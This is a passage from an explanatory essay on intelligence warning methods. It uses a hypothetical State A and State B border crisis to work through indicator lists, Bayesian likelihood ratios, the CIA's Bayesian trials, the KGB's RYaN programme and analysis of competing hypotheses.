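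Hardly any single entry meets the last standard, uniqueness. The slides partly reflect this by defining an indicator as a set of conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together without the event. Uniqueness is therefore mostly a property of the whole list, and analysts have to test for it separately.

Analysts then score every indicator at regular intervals. CIA's *Indications of Political Instability in Key Countries*, a quarterly from the 1980s, used five levels from "not of concern" to "serious concern" and marked whether concern had risen or fallen since the previous quarter. Analysts now often colour the cells so readers can quickly see which rows are getting worse. A similar table for Zambia, reproduced by Pherson Associates, covers ten quarters from the start of 1984. Concern about demonstrations, riots and strikes rose from negligible to substantial, while concern about ethnic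 and religious discontent stayed negligible.

Scores like these mean little unless the analysts define the levels beforehand. Another table in the slides defines them for an insurgency's presence inside a country. At the lowest level, most of the fighters are outside the country and have no safe havens in it. At the highest level, the great majority operate permanently inside the country, their headquarters has moved there, and they have abandoned most of their camps in the neighbouring state. With these definitions, two analysts who disagreed about the insurgency's prospects could still agree on which level applied.

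The same indicators may not work in every country, though a tidy grid can suggest that they do. In a 1988 article in the CIA's in-house journal, a writer who had been involved with the instability quarterly was "tempted to say no" to the idea of universal indicators. The article gives persuasive examples: harsh repression sets off unrest in one country and contains it in another, and riots may lead to further change or may relieve tension. A general list is a reasonable first draft, but people who know the country have to decide whether each indicator points toward or away from instability there.

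### A ten-line list for the border

State B's invasion list might look like this. The details are invented, but several of the lines adapt indicators that Grabo recommends.

| | Indicator | What would count as evidence | Who might see it | Stage | Bearing on invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State A prepares to cross the border river | Engineers train with far more mobile bridges than last year | Satellites, military attachés | Long | For |
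| 2 | It keeps reservists beyond the legal limit | Men from two or more provinces are still in uniform after three months | Families, local press | Medium | For |
| 3 | It takes over civilian transport | Haulage firms in two or more provinces lose lorries and drivers | Traders, rail staff | Medium | For |
| 4 | Its leaders clear their diaries | The president and defence minister cancel announced trips without explanation | Diplomats, news reports | Medium | For, but ambiguous |
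| 5 | It prepares for many wounded | Field hospitals near the border receive blood, and civilian hospitals lose surgeons | Satellites, hospital staff | Short | For |
| 6 | It expects to take prisoners | Interpreters and interrogators join front-line units | Agents, intercepted messages | Short | For |
| 7 | It orders the attack | A copy or reliable account of the order | Agents, intercepted messages; probably nobody | Immediate | For |
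| 8 | Live ammunition stays in the rear | Repeated clear views show no deliveries to the border units | Satellites, agents | Any | Against |
| 9 | Civilian life recovers | The army sends reservists home and returns the lorries | Families, traders | Any | Against |
| 10 | The border force leaves | Units reach their home bases by the announced date and take their supplies with them | Satellites, rail staff | Any | Against |

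The last three lines are on the list because they could lower the analysts' estimate. Without them, the list could only raise it. Line 8 is the strongest of the three because it concerns a step that State A cannot skip, but it counts only if the analysts could have clearly seen that step being taken.

None of the three gives lasting reassurance. The Soviet regiment that drew its ammunition in May 1968 was pulled back soon afterwards, but the invasion still came in August. When State B's analysts mark line 8 or line 10, they should also set a date to check it again.

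The phrase "two or more provinces" is a crude guard against counting one rumour several times. Line 7 is on the list although State B will probably never see the order, and if it does, analysts will have to ask whether State A planted it. A government that was only bluffing would find the actions in lines 2 and 3 burdensome, but it could still take them. The table does not settle how much each line should change the estimate.

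### Keeping the list and the files current

An indicator list is no use without good records behind it. Grabo wanted analysts to keep the original reports, with their sources, and to file them by the date of the event. Filing them by the date they arrived can hide the fact that several preparations began in the same week. She also warned against using the list's entries as file headings, because new developments may not fit them.

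Grabo's favourite tool was a chronology, a brief dated record of every action, rumour or oddity that might bear on an attack. It should include what one's own side and its allies have done, in case the adversary is reacting to them. An analyst does not have to show that two items are connected before writing them down. "While not all anomalies lead to crises", Grabo writes, "all crises are made up of anomalies". She admitted that chronologies take a lot of time, which is probably why few people keep them.

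Indicator lists go out of date, and Patton said this often happened quickly. The early American lists treated the Soviet Union, China and their allies as a single bloc, so analysts had to write separate lists after the Soviet Union and China fell out. Armies also change their methods. China's intervention in Korea in 1950 taught analysts a great deal, but Grabo did not consider it a sure guide to how a later Chinese army would act. The target may also learn what is on the list and adapt.

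Missiles caused a more basic problem because they left analysts with less time and less to observe. Patton hoped to write a better missile list once the United States had more experience with its own missiles and more information about Soviet ones. Grabo reported that by the early 1970s few analysts still believed a nuclear attack would come without an earlier crisis or other military preparations. The agencies had put their effort into finding those other signs. This was sensible, but it assumed that no government would attack without them.

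Pherson Associates recommend reviewing a list periodically but do not say how often. They warn that an outdated list can reinforce analysts' biases, encourage them to discard new evidence and falsely reassure readers. A fixed review date seems necessary, as does an extra review after any crisis that produced something the list had missed, which Grabo says every crisis does. Whoever removes an indicator should record why, or a successor may put it back.

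Another danger of long lists is that people start to tick boxes. "The mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning", Grabo writes, "and it never will". Patton had already heard suggestions for a machine that would store coded and weighted reports and give a "temperature" reading, with the likely place and time of danger. He was hesitant because much of the information was uncertain and the weights even more so, but he did not want to rule the idea out forever. A CIA paper on anticipating sudden changes similarly presents its methods as a supplement to expertise, not a replacement.

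Patton's one-sheet versions help with this, since people are more likely to think about ten lines than about three hundred. The long list and the old files still need to be kept. For about ten years, hardly anyone asked for the American studies of how the Soviet Union had reacted to the 1956 Hungarian revolt, but people suddenly wanted them in the summer of 1968, when Soviet troops were gathering around Czechoslovakia.

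## How can an analyst tell whether an indicator means anything?

State B's ten-line list records which way each indicator points, but not how far it should move anyone's estimate. That depends on the likelihood ratio (LR), which in symbols is:

LR = P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not-H)

Here H is the hypothesis that State A will invade, E is the evidence, and P(E | H) means the probability of seeing E if H is true. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is worthless for this question, however alarming it looks. To update an estimate, the analyst turns the prior probability into odds and multiplies:

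new odds = old odds × LR

This is Bayes' theorem in its simplest form. The multiplication is easy, and nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing the numbers.

### The border case in numbers

Suppose analysts in State B put the chance of an invasion by State A this autumn at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Large numbers of troops then move toward the border. The analysts think the probability of such a movement is 0.9 if an invasion is coming and 0.3 if it isn't, because State A's autumn exercises are usually smaller. The ratio of these two probabilities is 3, so the odds triple to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 per cent.

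Now suppose they had seen blood supplies moving forward instead. They give this a probability of 0.6 with an invasion and 0.05 without one. The ratio is 12, which raises the probability of invasion from 5 to about 39 per cent. Even with a ratio this high, an invasion is still less likely than not because the starting probability was so low.

The same figures show how much the absence of a sign should lower the probability of an invasion. The chance of no blood movement is 0.4 if an invasion is coming and 0.95 if it isn't, a ratio of about 0.42. If analysts have a clear view of the depots and see no blood moving, the probability therefore falls from 5 to about 2 per cent. Troop movements are the weaker sign of an invasion when they appear, but their absence is stronger evidence against one. The ratio for no troop movements is 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.14, which lowers the probability from 5 per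 cent to below 1 per cent.

All this assumes that the analysts would see the blood if it moved. If they would notice only half of these movements, seeing none multiplies the odds by about 0.72 instead of 0.42. An adversary that hides its preparations weakens the inference further.

### When two signs are partly the same sign

If troops and blood both move, an analyst can multiply the two ratios only if the two signs are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing the other. In that case, three times 12 is 36, which gives odds of 36 to 19, or about 65 per cent.

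The movements of troops and blood probably aren't independent signs. A large exercise may include the medical corps, which may practise with real supplies. Suppose that, once a large exercise has moved troops, the probability of blood moving is 0.15 rather than 0.05, while the probability of it moving before an invasion stays at 0.6. The blood then has a likelihood ratio of 4. The two signs together multiply the odds of an invasion by 12, which makes the probability of an invasion about 39 per cent.

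That is the same answer as for the blood alone. With these figures, nearly every movement of blood without an invasion happens during an exercise that has also moved troops, so an analyst who knows about the blood learns nothing more from the troops. The difference between 65 and 39 per cent comes entirely from how often troops also move when blood moves without an invasion, which an ordinary indicator list does not record.

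In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick describes how the same problem gets worse as a crisis develops. A large country has threatened a small neighbour for weeks, with grim warnings and military alerts. By then, the only plausible alternative to an invasion is extreme pressure short of war. Troops are almost as likely to move to the border under that alternative as under an invasion, so the likelihood ratio for troop movements is close to 1. Reports that arrive this late, when everyone is paying attention, may therefore be the least useful for judging whether an invasion is coming.

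The result also depends on the prior. An analyst who treats the two signs as independent would move from a prior of 1 per cent to about 27 per cent, or from 20 per cent to 90 per cent.

### The Indicators Validator

Few analysts do this arithmetic. Pherson Associates teach a simpler test called the Indicators Validator. A group writes mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a grid and its indicators down the side. It then rates how likely each indicator is to appear in each scenario, on a five-point scale from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". The group moves the most diagnostic indicators to the top, drops those with few "unlikely" ratings, and checks that every scenario still has enough indicators. State B's grid might begin like this:

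| Indicator | Invasion | Bluff | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks mass near the border | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly likely |
| Blood reaches the field hospitals | Likely | Could appear | Highly unlikely |
| State A issues a public ultimatum | Could appear | Highly likely | Highly unlikely |
| Units go home on the announced date | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Highly likely |

The group would drop the tanks, however frightening they are, and keep the other three lines. The exercise is worth the hour it takes because it makes the group ask what each sign would look like if their favourite explanation were wrong.

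The Validator leaves out the prior, so the grid shows that blood supplies favour an invasion over an exercise, but not how likely an invasion was beforehand. It also rates each indicator separately. Pherson Associates tell groups to look for redundant indicators when they write the list, but two that overlap only partly, such as blood supplies and missing surgeons, could both pass. An analyst might then count one medical exercise as two pieces of evidence.

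The name "validator" also overstates what the method does. The ratings are the expectations of the people who chose the indicators, and no step compares them with what happened in past cases. To make that comparison, State B could count how often blood supplies were moved in the past twenty autumns without a war following.

Verbal ratings can also hide useful evidence. Suppose fuel reaches the border units with a probability of 0.99 before an invasion and 0.9 before an exercise. The group rates both as "highly likely" and so drops the indicator. Yet if the fuel never arrived, the odds of an invasion rather than an exercise would fall tenfold.

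Some of these gaps were known long before Pherson Associates' 2012 slides. In the early 1960s, Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* had five experienced judges rate 28 of the 123 indicators on the National Indications Center's list against each of seven hypotheses, ranging from surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis. The judges agreed closely on many of the 28. Perhaps the most useful result was that some of their disagreements disappeared once they settled what the hypotheses meant.

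Ramsey and Boerner then compared the average ratings of eight of these indicators. The averages for limited war and guerrilla warfare were very similar, so an analyst could hardly use those eight to tell the two apart. Ramsey and Boerner admitted that the judges had considered each indicator alone, whereas analysts in practice weigh them in pairs or clusters. They also admitted that the ratings did not account for how likely anyone was to detect each indicator.

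### The CIA's Bayesian trials

The CIA tried the full calculation on real problems between 1967 and 1976. The idea came from psychologists at the University of Michigan, who had found that people revise their beliefs too little when they get new evidence. In one of their experiments, students judged how much more likely each event in a scenario was under war than under peace. When the students' own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically judged the overall odds to be about 2 to 1. If analysts also underreact to evidence, a machine that multiplies their judgments should give earlier warning.

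Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* recounts the CIA's first trial, which replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis. The starting odds, in January 1962, were 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. The analysts gave each item of evidence a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating between 0 and 1, then raised the ratio to the power of the rating so that less reliable evidence moved the odds less. One item was a report that a Cuban, possibly Che Guevara, had compared NATO's bases to a belt around the Soviet Union and said Cuba would be the buckle. They gave it a ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5, so it multiplied the odds by only about 1.2.

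The analysts also had to decide what counted as one item. Before 1962 the CIA had more than 200 agent and refugee reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of them. Counting each report separately would have let the most talked-about event dominate the result, so the analysts treated several reports of one event as a single item. This removed much of the double counting but left so few items that the starting odds strongly influenced the answer.

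By mid-September the calculation gave odds of 3 to 1 against missiles, which supported the official estimate of the time. By the end of the first week of October it gave even odds, about a week before photographs confirmed that the missiles were there. The people who assigned the ratios in 1967 already knew the outcome, which makes this result less impressive. Zlotnick wanted the ratios to reflect how analysts had read the evidence at the time, but nobody can fully forget an outcome that famous. His suggestion that analysts report how far the odds have moved is more persuasive, because a tenfold shift since January, for example, deserves a minister's attention even if nobody trusts the starting figure.

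A live trial avoids hindsight. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes one in which six senior analysts from six CIA offices estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would attack China in September 1969. Their first estimates, on 30 August, ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Every week they gave a new intuitive estimate. They also listed the events that had influenced them, merged these into one list, and judged how likely each event was if an attack was coming and if it was not. Bayes' theorem turned those judgments into a second estimate for each analyst.

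The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated figure had always been lower than the intuitive one, and so closer to the outcome. For the sixth, who had started at 85 per cent, it was always higher. These results come from a single question, and any method that lowered people's estimates would have done well on it. Advocates of the method expected the calculated figures to be higher than the intuitive ones before a real attack, but this trial could not test that. Fisk did not conclude that the method forecast better than intuition.

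He valued the record it left. Before the trial, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check whether they had. The weekly figures showed, for example, that one analyst considered the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking irrelevant while another took it as a strong sign against war, so a supervisor could at least ask them about the difference.

In the last and longest trial, the CIA's Office of Political Research issued three series of periodic reports, on the possibility of a North Vietnamese offensive, a war between China and the Soviet Union, and a war between Israel and its neighbours. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes the Middle East series, which ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976. Analysts in different offices submitted items, a coordinator circulated the combined list, and each analyst independently rated the items.

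Most items changed the probability estimates very little. In one example, Israel's finance minister says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst gives this statement a probability of 0.99 if Israel is planning to attack Syria and 0.8 if it isn't, so the estimated chance of an attack rises from 10 to 12 per cent.

The office also had to work around problems that the formula does not solve. Analysts who thought two items overlapped rated only one of them. Because people seldom report that nothing happened, the coordinator sometimes added a question about how likely it was that only the reported events would have occurred and been seen. Evidence also went out of date, since a remark that bore on an attack in the next 30 days might have little bearing on the 30 days after that. The office therefore dropped older items and recalculated from the original priors, which it also revised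 from time to time.

Schweitzer reports that the studies correctly predicted "non-events". None of the wars in the three series broke out while the office was following them, and the calculated figures moved toward "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did. He admits that nobody could know the method's predictive value until one of the feared events happened. Zlotnick had already pointed out that tomorrow usually resembles today, so a fair test needs a great many trials to include a few surprises.

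The practice later lapsed, and the reasons have to be partly inferred. Schweitzer's own list of limitations suggests several. The procedure was too cumbersome for a crisis, and the printed reports were at least three days old when they reached readers. The procedure also needed a steady flow of evidence and a question with distinct answers, while real disputes often end in something between war and peace. Some analysts needed constant retraining in probabilities. A few adjusted their ratings to get the result they wanted, until the office stopped putting names on the calculated lines. It probably also mattered that nobody could point to a success, and that an office could keep the shared list of evidence, which participants liked, without doing the calculations.

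CIA analysts also used Bayes' theorem to identify military units in photographs. They might judge, for instance, that a group of ten tanks had a 90 per cent chance of appearing in a motorised rifle battalion and a 10 per cent chance of appearing in an infantry unit. These figures began as expert guesses, but the analysts later supplemented them with a study of known units. This gave the method a firmer basis than it had for the remarks of finance ministers, where no such study was possible.

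### RYaN: a list with only one hypothesis

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, began a programme called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told officers that May that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the programme. After 1982, the coming deployment of American Pershing II missiles in West Germany also influenced it. Those missiles could reach Soviet territory in an estimated four to six minutes.

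A cable of February 1983 told each KGB station abroad to "uncover any plans in preparation" for a nuclear attack. It is public because Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, smuggled it out of the embassy, according to CrimeReads. The cable's 20 tasks included finding out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held, and what church leaders were doing. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, considers many of the tasks very poor indicators, though it thinks that watching missile depots and the people who made nuclear decisions might have given real warning.

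The same indicator can be strong evidence in one setting and weak evidence in another, as the blood banks show. Fresh blood at a field hospital is hard to explain without a coming battle. But blood stocks in London can also rise after an appeal for donors, and a government planning a surprise nuclear strike might not increase them.

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) has the same weakness on a larger scale. None of its political indicators would count against an attack. They include a full car park at the White House, ministries working on Sundays, and officials leaving dinners early, all of which would happen in any serious crisis and some of which would happen in a budget dispute.

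The list was also inconsistent about whether an exercise counted as an innocent explanation. One entry excludes unusual staff activity that is part of a large NATO exercise, but another covers units kept at high readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises". According to the 1983 cable, an attack would probably come under the guise of manoeuvres. That was possible, but the assumption meant that an innocent exercise could count as evidence of war. NATO's Able Archer exercise that November involved protective suits and new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and the wider manoeuvres around it included an airlift of 16,000 American troops. All of these resembled entries on the list. Soon afterwards the Soviet defence minister complained publicly that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment for attack.

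By 1986 the catalogue had 292 indicators, and East German intelligence reported that it could cover 226 of them to some degree. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer found no sign in the East German files that either service had weighted the indicators numerically or set a total that would indicate a coming attack.

Counting only the indicators that appear can greatly overstate the odds of an attack. Suppose each of the 226 has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary month and a 10 per cent chance in the month before an attack. About 11 will appear in an ordinary month. Each one that appears has a ratio of 2, so an officer who treats them as independent and counts only those 11 will multiply the odds of an attack by about 2,000. Counting the 215 that did not appear as well would instead reduce the odds to about a fiftieth of their starting value.

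The reporting rules made this worse. Gordievsky later said that officers had to send alarming information even if they did not believe it, and that Moscow was then "duly alarmed" and asked for more. If officers will send a worrying report whether or not an attack is coming, the report has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Twenty such reports from twenty capitals are no better as evidence, because the officers were all responding to the same request.

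How much harm this did is still in dispute. Most of the 1983 cable is available only in Gordievsky's translation, though files from several Eastern European archives broadly support his account. Jones thinks the full catalogue looks more rational than the shorter list Gordievsky published. For example, it identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. The last chairman of the KGB recalled the programme as a stream of reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days, which does not suggest that it spread panic. Andropov had said privately in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

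The National Security Archive found no evidence that the Soviet Union was about to launch its missiles during Able Archer. But Fischer argues that the KGB wanted warning early enough to strike first, in which case a false alarm could have been catastrophic. In August 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterparts that RYaN's indicators needed revision, and worried about "the problem of not getting deceived" by them. The programme continued after most of the tension that had produced it eased. A September 1987 report on indicators of a sudden nuclear missile attack covered the elimination of NATO's intermediate-range missiles, and the KGB was still compiling these reports every month in April 1989.

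## How does analysis of competing hypotheses work?

Officers using RYaN's list looked for signs of one event, and nothing in the list prompted them to ask what else might produce the same signs. Richards Heuer designed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to prevent this kind of mistake.

Heuer was a CIA operations officer for 24 years before he moved to the agency's analytical side in 1975. According to the CIA's obituary, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, the method grew out of a dispute over Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector. Nosenko claimed to know whether the Soviet Union had a mole inside the CIA or had played any part in President Kennedy's assassination. His case officer, Pete Bagley, compiled a huge file to argue that the KGB had sent him to deceive the Americans. Bruce Solie of the CIA's Office of Security argued that he was genuine. Heuer read Bagley and was persuaded, then read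 Solie and changed his mind. He wondered how two opposite cases could both be so convincing, and decided that each man had argued like a lawyer, picking the evidence that suited his side.

Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), a chapter in his book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, makes this complaint more generally. Most analysts start with the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. Decision theorists call this satisficing, or taking the first solution that seems good enough. It goes wrong because most of the supporting evidence usually fits other explanations too. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. He also thought few people could hold several hypotheses in their heads and test every new report against all of them, so he had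 analysts do it on paper.

### The eight steps

1. A group of analysts with different backgrounds lists the possible hypotheses. Heuer thought more than seven might be unmanageable.
2. They list the significant evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but haven't.
3. They draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
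4. They reword the hypotheses if necessary and take out evidence that doesn't help to separate them.
5. They draw tentative conclusions, trying to disprove each hypothesis rather than prove it.
6. They check how far the result depends on a few items that could be wrong, misleading or planted.
7. They report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones they think are wrong.
8. They name future events that would change their minds.

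Heuer considered step 3 perhaps the most important and the most likely to be misunderstood by analysts. In this step they work across the rows, taking one item of evidence at a time and asking how well it fits each hypothesis. They don't work down the columns to judge each hypothesis as a whole until step 5. An analyst who starts with the columns will probably begin with a favourite hypothesis and go back to collecting support for it.

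### The border case in a matrix

Suppose State B's analysts have six items of evidence about the troops on their border. They mark each item C if it is consistent with a hypothesis, I if it is inconsistent and II if it is very inconsistent. An I counts as one point against the hypothesis, a II as two and a C as zero.

| | Evidence | Invasion | Bluff | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tanks mass near the border | C | C | C |
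| 2 | State A says it is holding an exercise | C | C | C |
| 3 | State A keeps reservists beyond the legal limit | C | C | I |
| 4 | A lorry driver reports blood reaching the field hospitals | C | I | II |
| 5 | State A has made no public demand | C | I | C |
| 6 | Live ammunition has not reached the border units | I | C | C |
| | **Points against** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

Row 5 is evidence that something has not happened, in this case that State A has not published a demand. An invader hoping for surprise has no reason to publish one, and an exercise doesn't need one. A bluff works only if the neighbour knows what to concede, so the lack of a public demand counts against that hypothesis. But State A could have made its demand privately, so the analysts mark an I rather than a II. They are similarly cautious in row 6, because the ammunition could still arrive.

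In step 4 the analysts remove the tanks and the official statement, which fit every hypothesis, and record them on a separate list. This leaves the scores unchanged, but they can now see that their conclusion rests on four items. Heuer says that analysts who use the method often discover how few facts their opinions depend on.

Invasion has the fewest points against it, so it ranks as the most likely hypothesis. In step 6, the analysts re-examine the lorry driver's account. If he is wrong, row 4 no longer counts and each hypothesis has one point against it. The ranking therefore depends on one man's account, so the analysts should next look for a second source for it.

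The analysts might report that invasion is the leading hypothesis by a narrow margin, explain why, and warn that this ranking depends on an unconfirmed report. They would also list what to watch for. Deliveries of ammunition would remove the only evidence against an invasion, and a public ultimatum would make a bluff more likely. If State A sent its reservists home, the analysts would have to reconsider the exercise hypothesis.

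### Why count only the evidence against?

Heuer has analysts try to disprove hypotheses because anyone can compile a long list of facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, while evidence that clearly contradicts one is much harder to find. He took the idea from science, where researchers try to refute hypotheses and tentatively keep those that survive. Randolph Pherson, Heuer's later co-author, described ACH as an application of Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, argues that ACH does not apply Popper's philosophy.

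Popper's argument was about falsification, which requires a strict logical contradiction. A theory is false if it implies that something must be observable under given conditions and it isn't. Hardly any row in the border matrix contradicts a hypothesis this strictly. Proof that State A's troops would have no ammunition on the day would rule out an invasion, but keeping reservists too long only makes an exercise less likely. Most I marks in a real matrix will be of this weaker kind.

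That undermines the reason for ignoring support. If one of the listed hypotheses is true, evidence that makes an exercise less likely must make at least one of the others more likely, so the same evidence counts both against one hypothesis and for another. Niemoczynski adds that Popper never treated a theory as probably true because it had survived testing, whereas ACH ranks the least contradicted hypothesis as the most likely. That hypothesis may have survived only because nobody has yet found the evidence against it.

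Another of his objections seems unfair to Heuer. He says ACH may dismiss a hypothesis because the expected evidence is missing, and uses Indian nuclear testing as an example. But Heuer used India's 1998 tests to warn against this. Heuer told analysts to keep a hypothesis that was unproven but not disproved, and to ask whether they could realistically expect to see preparations that India was trying to hide.

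Niemoczynski proposes that analysts rate how well each hypothesis explains each item of evidence, from 1 to 5, and choose the hypothesis with the highest total. This method counts supporting evidence, but it still ignores how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. Two of the three hypotheses in his worked example, that India is not testing and that the tremors are natural, also overlap.

### Weights and software

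Heuer knew that the count was rough, since a rumour and a clear photograph can get the same mark. In 2004 he helped a team at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a computing laboratory in California, build a program that lets analysts weight the evidence. *ACH0* (Good, Shrager and colleagues, 2004) explains that the program doubles the points from high-weight evidence and halves those from low-weight evidence.

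Weighting the evidence can easily change which hypothesis seems most likely. Suppose State B's analysts give the lorry driver a low weight and the clear satellite views of the ammunition depots a high one. Invasion and exercise now each have 2 points against them and bluff has 1.5, so bluff replaces invasion as the most likely explanation.

The program also gives each hypothesis a score that looks like a probability. Each score starts at 1. For evidence of medium weight, the program multiplies the score by 0.85 for every I and by about 0.72 for every II. It then scales the scores so that they add up to 100 per cent. The original border matrix gives invasion 39 per cent, bluff 33 and exercise 28. Another of the program's settings replaces 0.85 with 0.78, which changes the figures to 42, 33 and 25. Good and colleagues warn users not to confuse these scores with a proper probability model, but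 I suspect many ministers would never hear that warning.

Later versions of ACH ask analysts for more judgments. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes the PARC tool, in which analysts rate the credibility and relevance of each item of evidence as well as its consistency. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) replaces the count with a formal calculation that includes starting probabilities. The simple count is still used. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models generate hypotheses, includes ACH among its procedures and ranks the least contradicted hypothesis first.

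### The same evidence under Bayes' rule

Suppose State B's analysts have five independent items of evidence. Each has a probability of 0.9 if State A is going to invade and 0.6 if it is bluffing. The analysts would expect to see every item in either case, so they mark all ten cells C. Neither hypothesis has any points against it, so ACH produces a tie. In step 4 the analysts might even discard all five items as undiagnostic.

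Under Bayes' rule, each item has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Five of them together give 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1 in favour of invasion. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, invasion now has a probability of 88 per cent. The PARC program's score would not have shown this, because it leaves out the CC marks that analysts can enter for "very consistent".

Adding a sixth item of evidence can make the two methods rank different hypotheses first. Say the item has a probability of 0.4 under invasion and 0.6 under bluff, and the analysts mark anything below 0.5 as inconsistent. They would mark it as inconsistent with invasion but not with bluff, so ACH now ranks bluff first. Under Bayes' rule, the odds still favour invasion by about 5 to 1.

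ACH also doesn't account for the prior probability of each hypothesis. Suppose that State A has bluffed 19 times for every time it has invaded. The original five items of evidence then raise the probability of invasion to only about 29 per cent, instead of 88, but the matrix looks the same. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) make the same criticism in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. In their experiment, only 3 of the 25 analysts who used ACH took account of the prior probabilities, compared with 13 of the 25 who worked without it.

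Adding the prior as another row gives it too little weight. An analyst could add such a row, since Heuer counts assumptions as evidence, and *Bayes’ Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, a forum post broadly sympathetic to Heuer, does so in its example. But in the PARC program's multiplied version, the strongest possible mark cuts a hypothesis's score roughly in half, while State A's record of bluffing justifies cutting it to a nineteenth.

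The word "consistent" is also ambiguous. An analyst might ask how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, or how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. Pope and Jøsang repeat an example from two researchers at MITRE, a US research organisation, in which analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. The analysts associate krypton with uranium enrichment and conclude that the country probably has a nuclear programme. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so an oil-rich country might well have the gas without a nuclear programme.

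Pope and Jøsang think Heuer's instructions allow either reading. That is true of the basic marks, but Heuer also suggests an optional refinement in which analysts fill each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the items of evidence are independent, an analyst can multiply these probabilities down each column and then needs only a prior for each hypothesis to apply Bayes' rule.

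Items of evidence often aren't independent, and Karvetski and Mandel point out that ACH gives analysts no guidance on how to divide up their evidence or what to do when items are related. The lorry driver's story would count three times if three reports of it each had their own row.

### The case for the matrix

Heuer told analysts to make the decision themselves rather than let the count in the matrix settle it. If they disagreed with the result, they had probably left out something that was influencing them and should go back and add it. This advice is sensible, but it also lets a stubborn analyst keep adding rows of evidence until their preferred hypothesis comes out ahead.

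Good and colleagues defend the method as practical. They argue that a full probability calculation needs many figures that analysts seldom have, and that people don't keep using impractical methods. The CIA's Bayesian trials support them on this point. An analyst can complete a matrix by hand in an afternoon, and a colleague who dislikes probabilities can still read it.

The method also leaves an audit trail. If State A does invade, a reviewer can see which evidence the analysts had and how they interpreted each item. Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* emphasizes this sort of benefit most, and describes structured techniques as thinking tools whose written record people can review and revise as events develop.

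The record also helps analysts find where they disagree. Suppose two of State B's analysts are arguing about whether State A is bluffing. They fill in separate matrices and find that they differ in one cell. One thinks a bluffer would not bother to move blood supplies, and the other thinks it might. Changing that cell from I (inconsistent) to C (consistent) gives the bluff hypothesis the same score as invasion. The analysts can then look up what State A did in its earlier bluffs.

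ACH's greatest strength is that it makes analysts write down hypotheses they would otherwise have ignored. The hypothesis of a military exercise gets its own column even if everyone expects a war. This is consistent with probability theory, since Bayes' rule also compares each hypothesis with its rivals. Heuer found that considering the alternatives often made analysts less sure of their first answer.

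Analysts can get these benefits without adding up the marks. *GroundWork* (2026) describes an AI tool that filled in a matrix for two opposing five-year judgments about American dependence on China for magnets. Neither judgment had much support, and most of the evidence described problems that both sides accepted. The analyst couldn't pick between the judgments, but knew that the answer depended on whether the United States and its allies could expand their own processing and magnet production fast enough.

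## Do structured techniques improve analysts' judgment?

In 2004 Congress made structured analytic techniques compulsory in US intelligence work, though hardly anyone had tested them. The US government's handbook calls analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) "a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data but offers no evidence for this, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*.

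Researchers have since run a handful of experiments, nearly all on ACH. Some measured accuracy, or how close people's probabilities came to the right ones. Others measured coherence, or whether the probabilities obeyed basic rules, such as adding up to 100 per cent when exactly one hypothesis must be true. Researchers also looked at confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and how well people picked out useful evidence. ACH did better on some of these measures than on others.

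### The first experiments

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published an early test of structured hypothesis testing in January 2000. He gave analysts at military intelligence centres two problems, each with fewer than 20 items of evidence. The method markedly improved their accuracy on one problem and made little difference on the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) presented Folker's work as a reason to use more structured methods, but success on one problem out of two is weak support for that conclusion.

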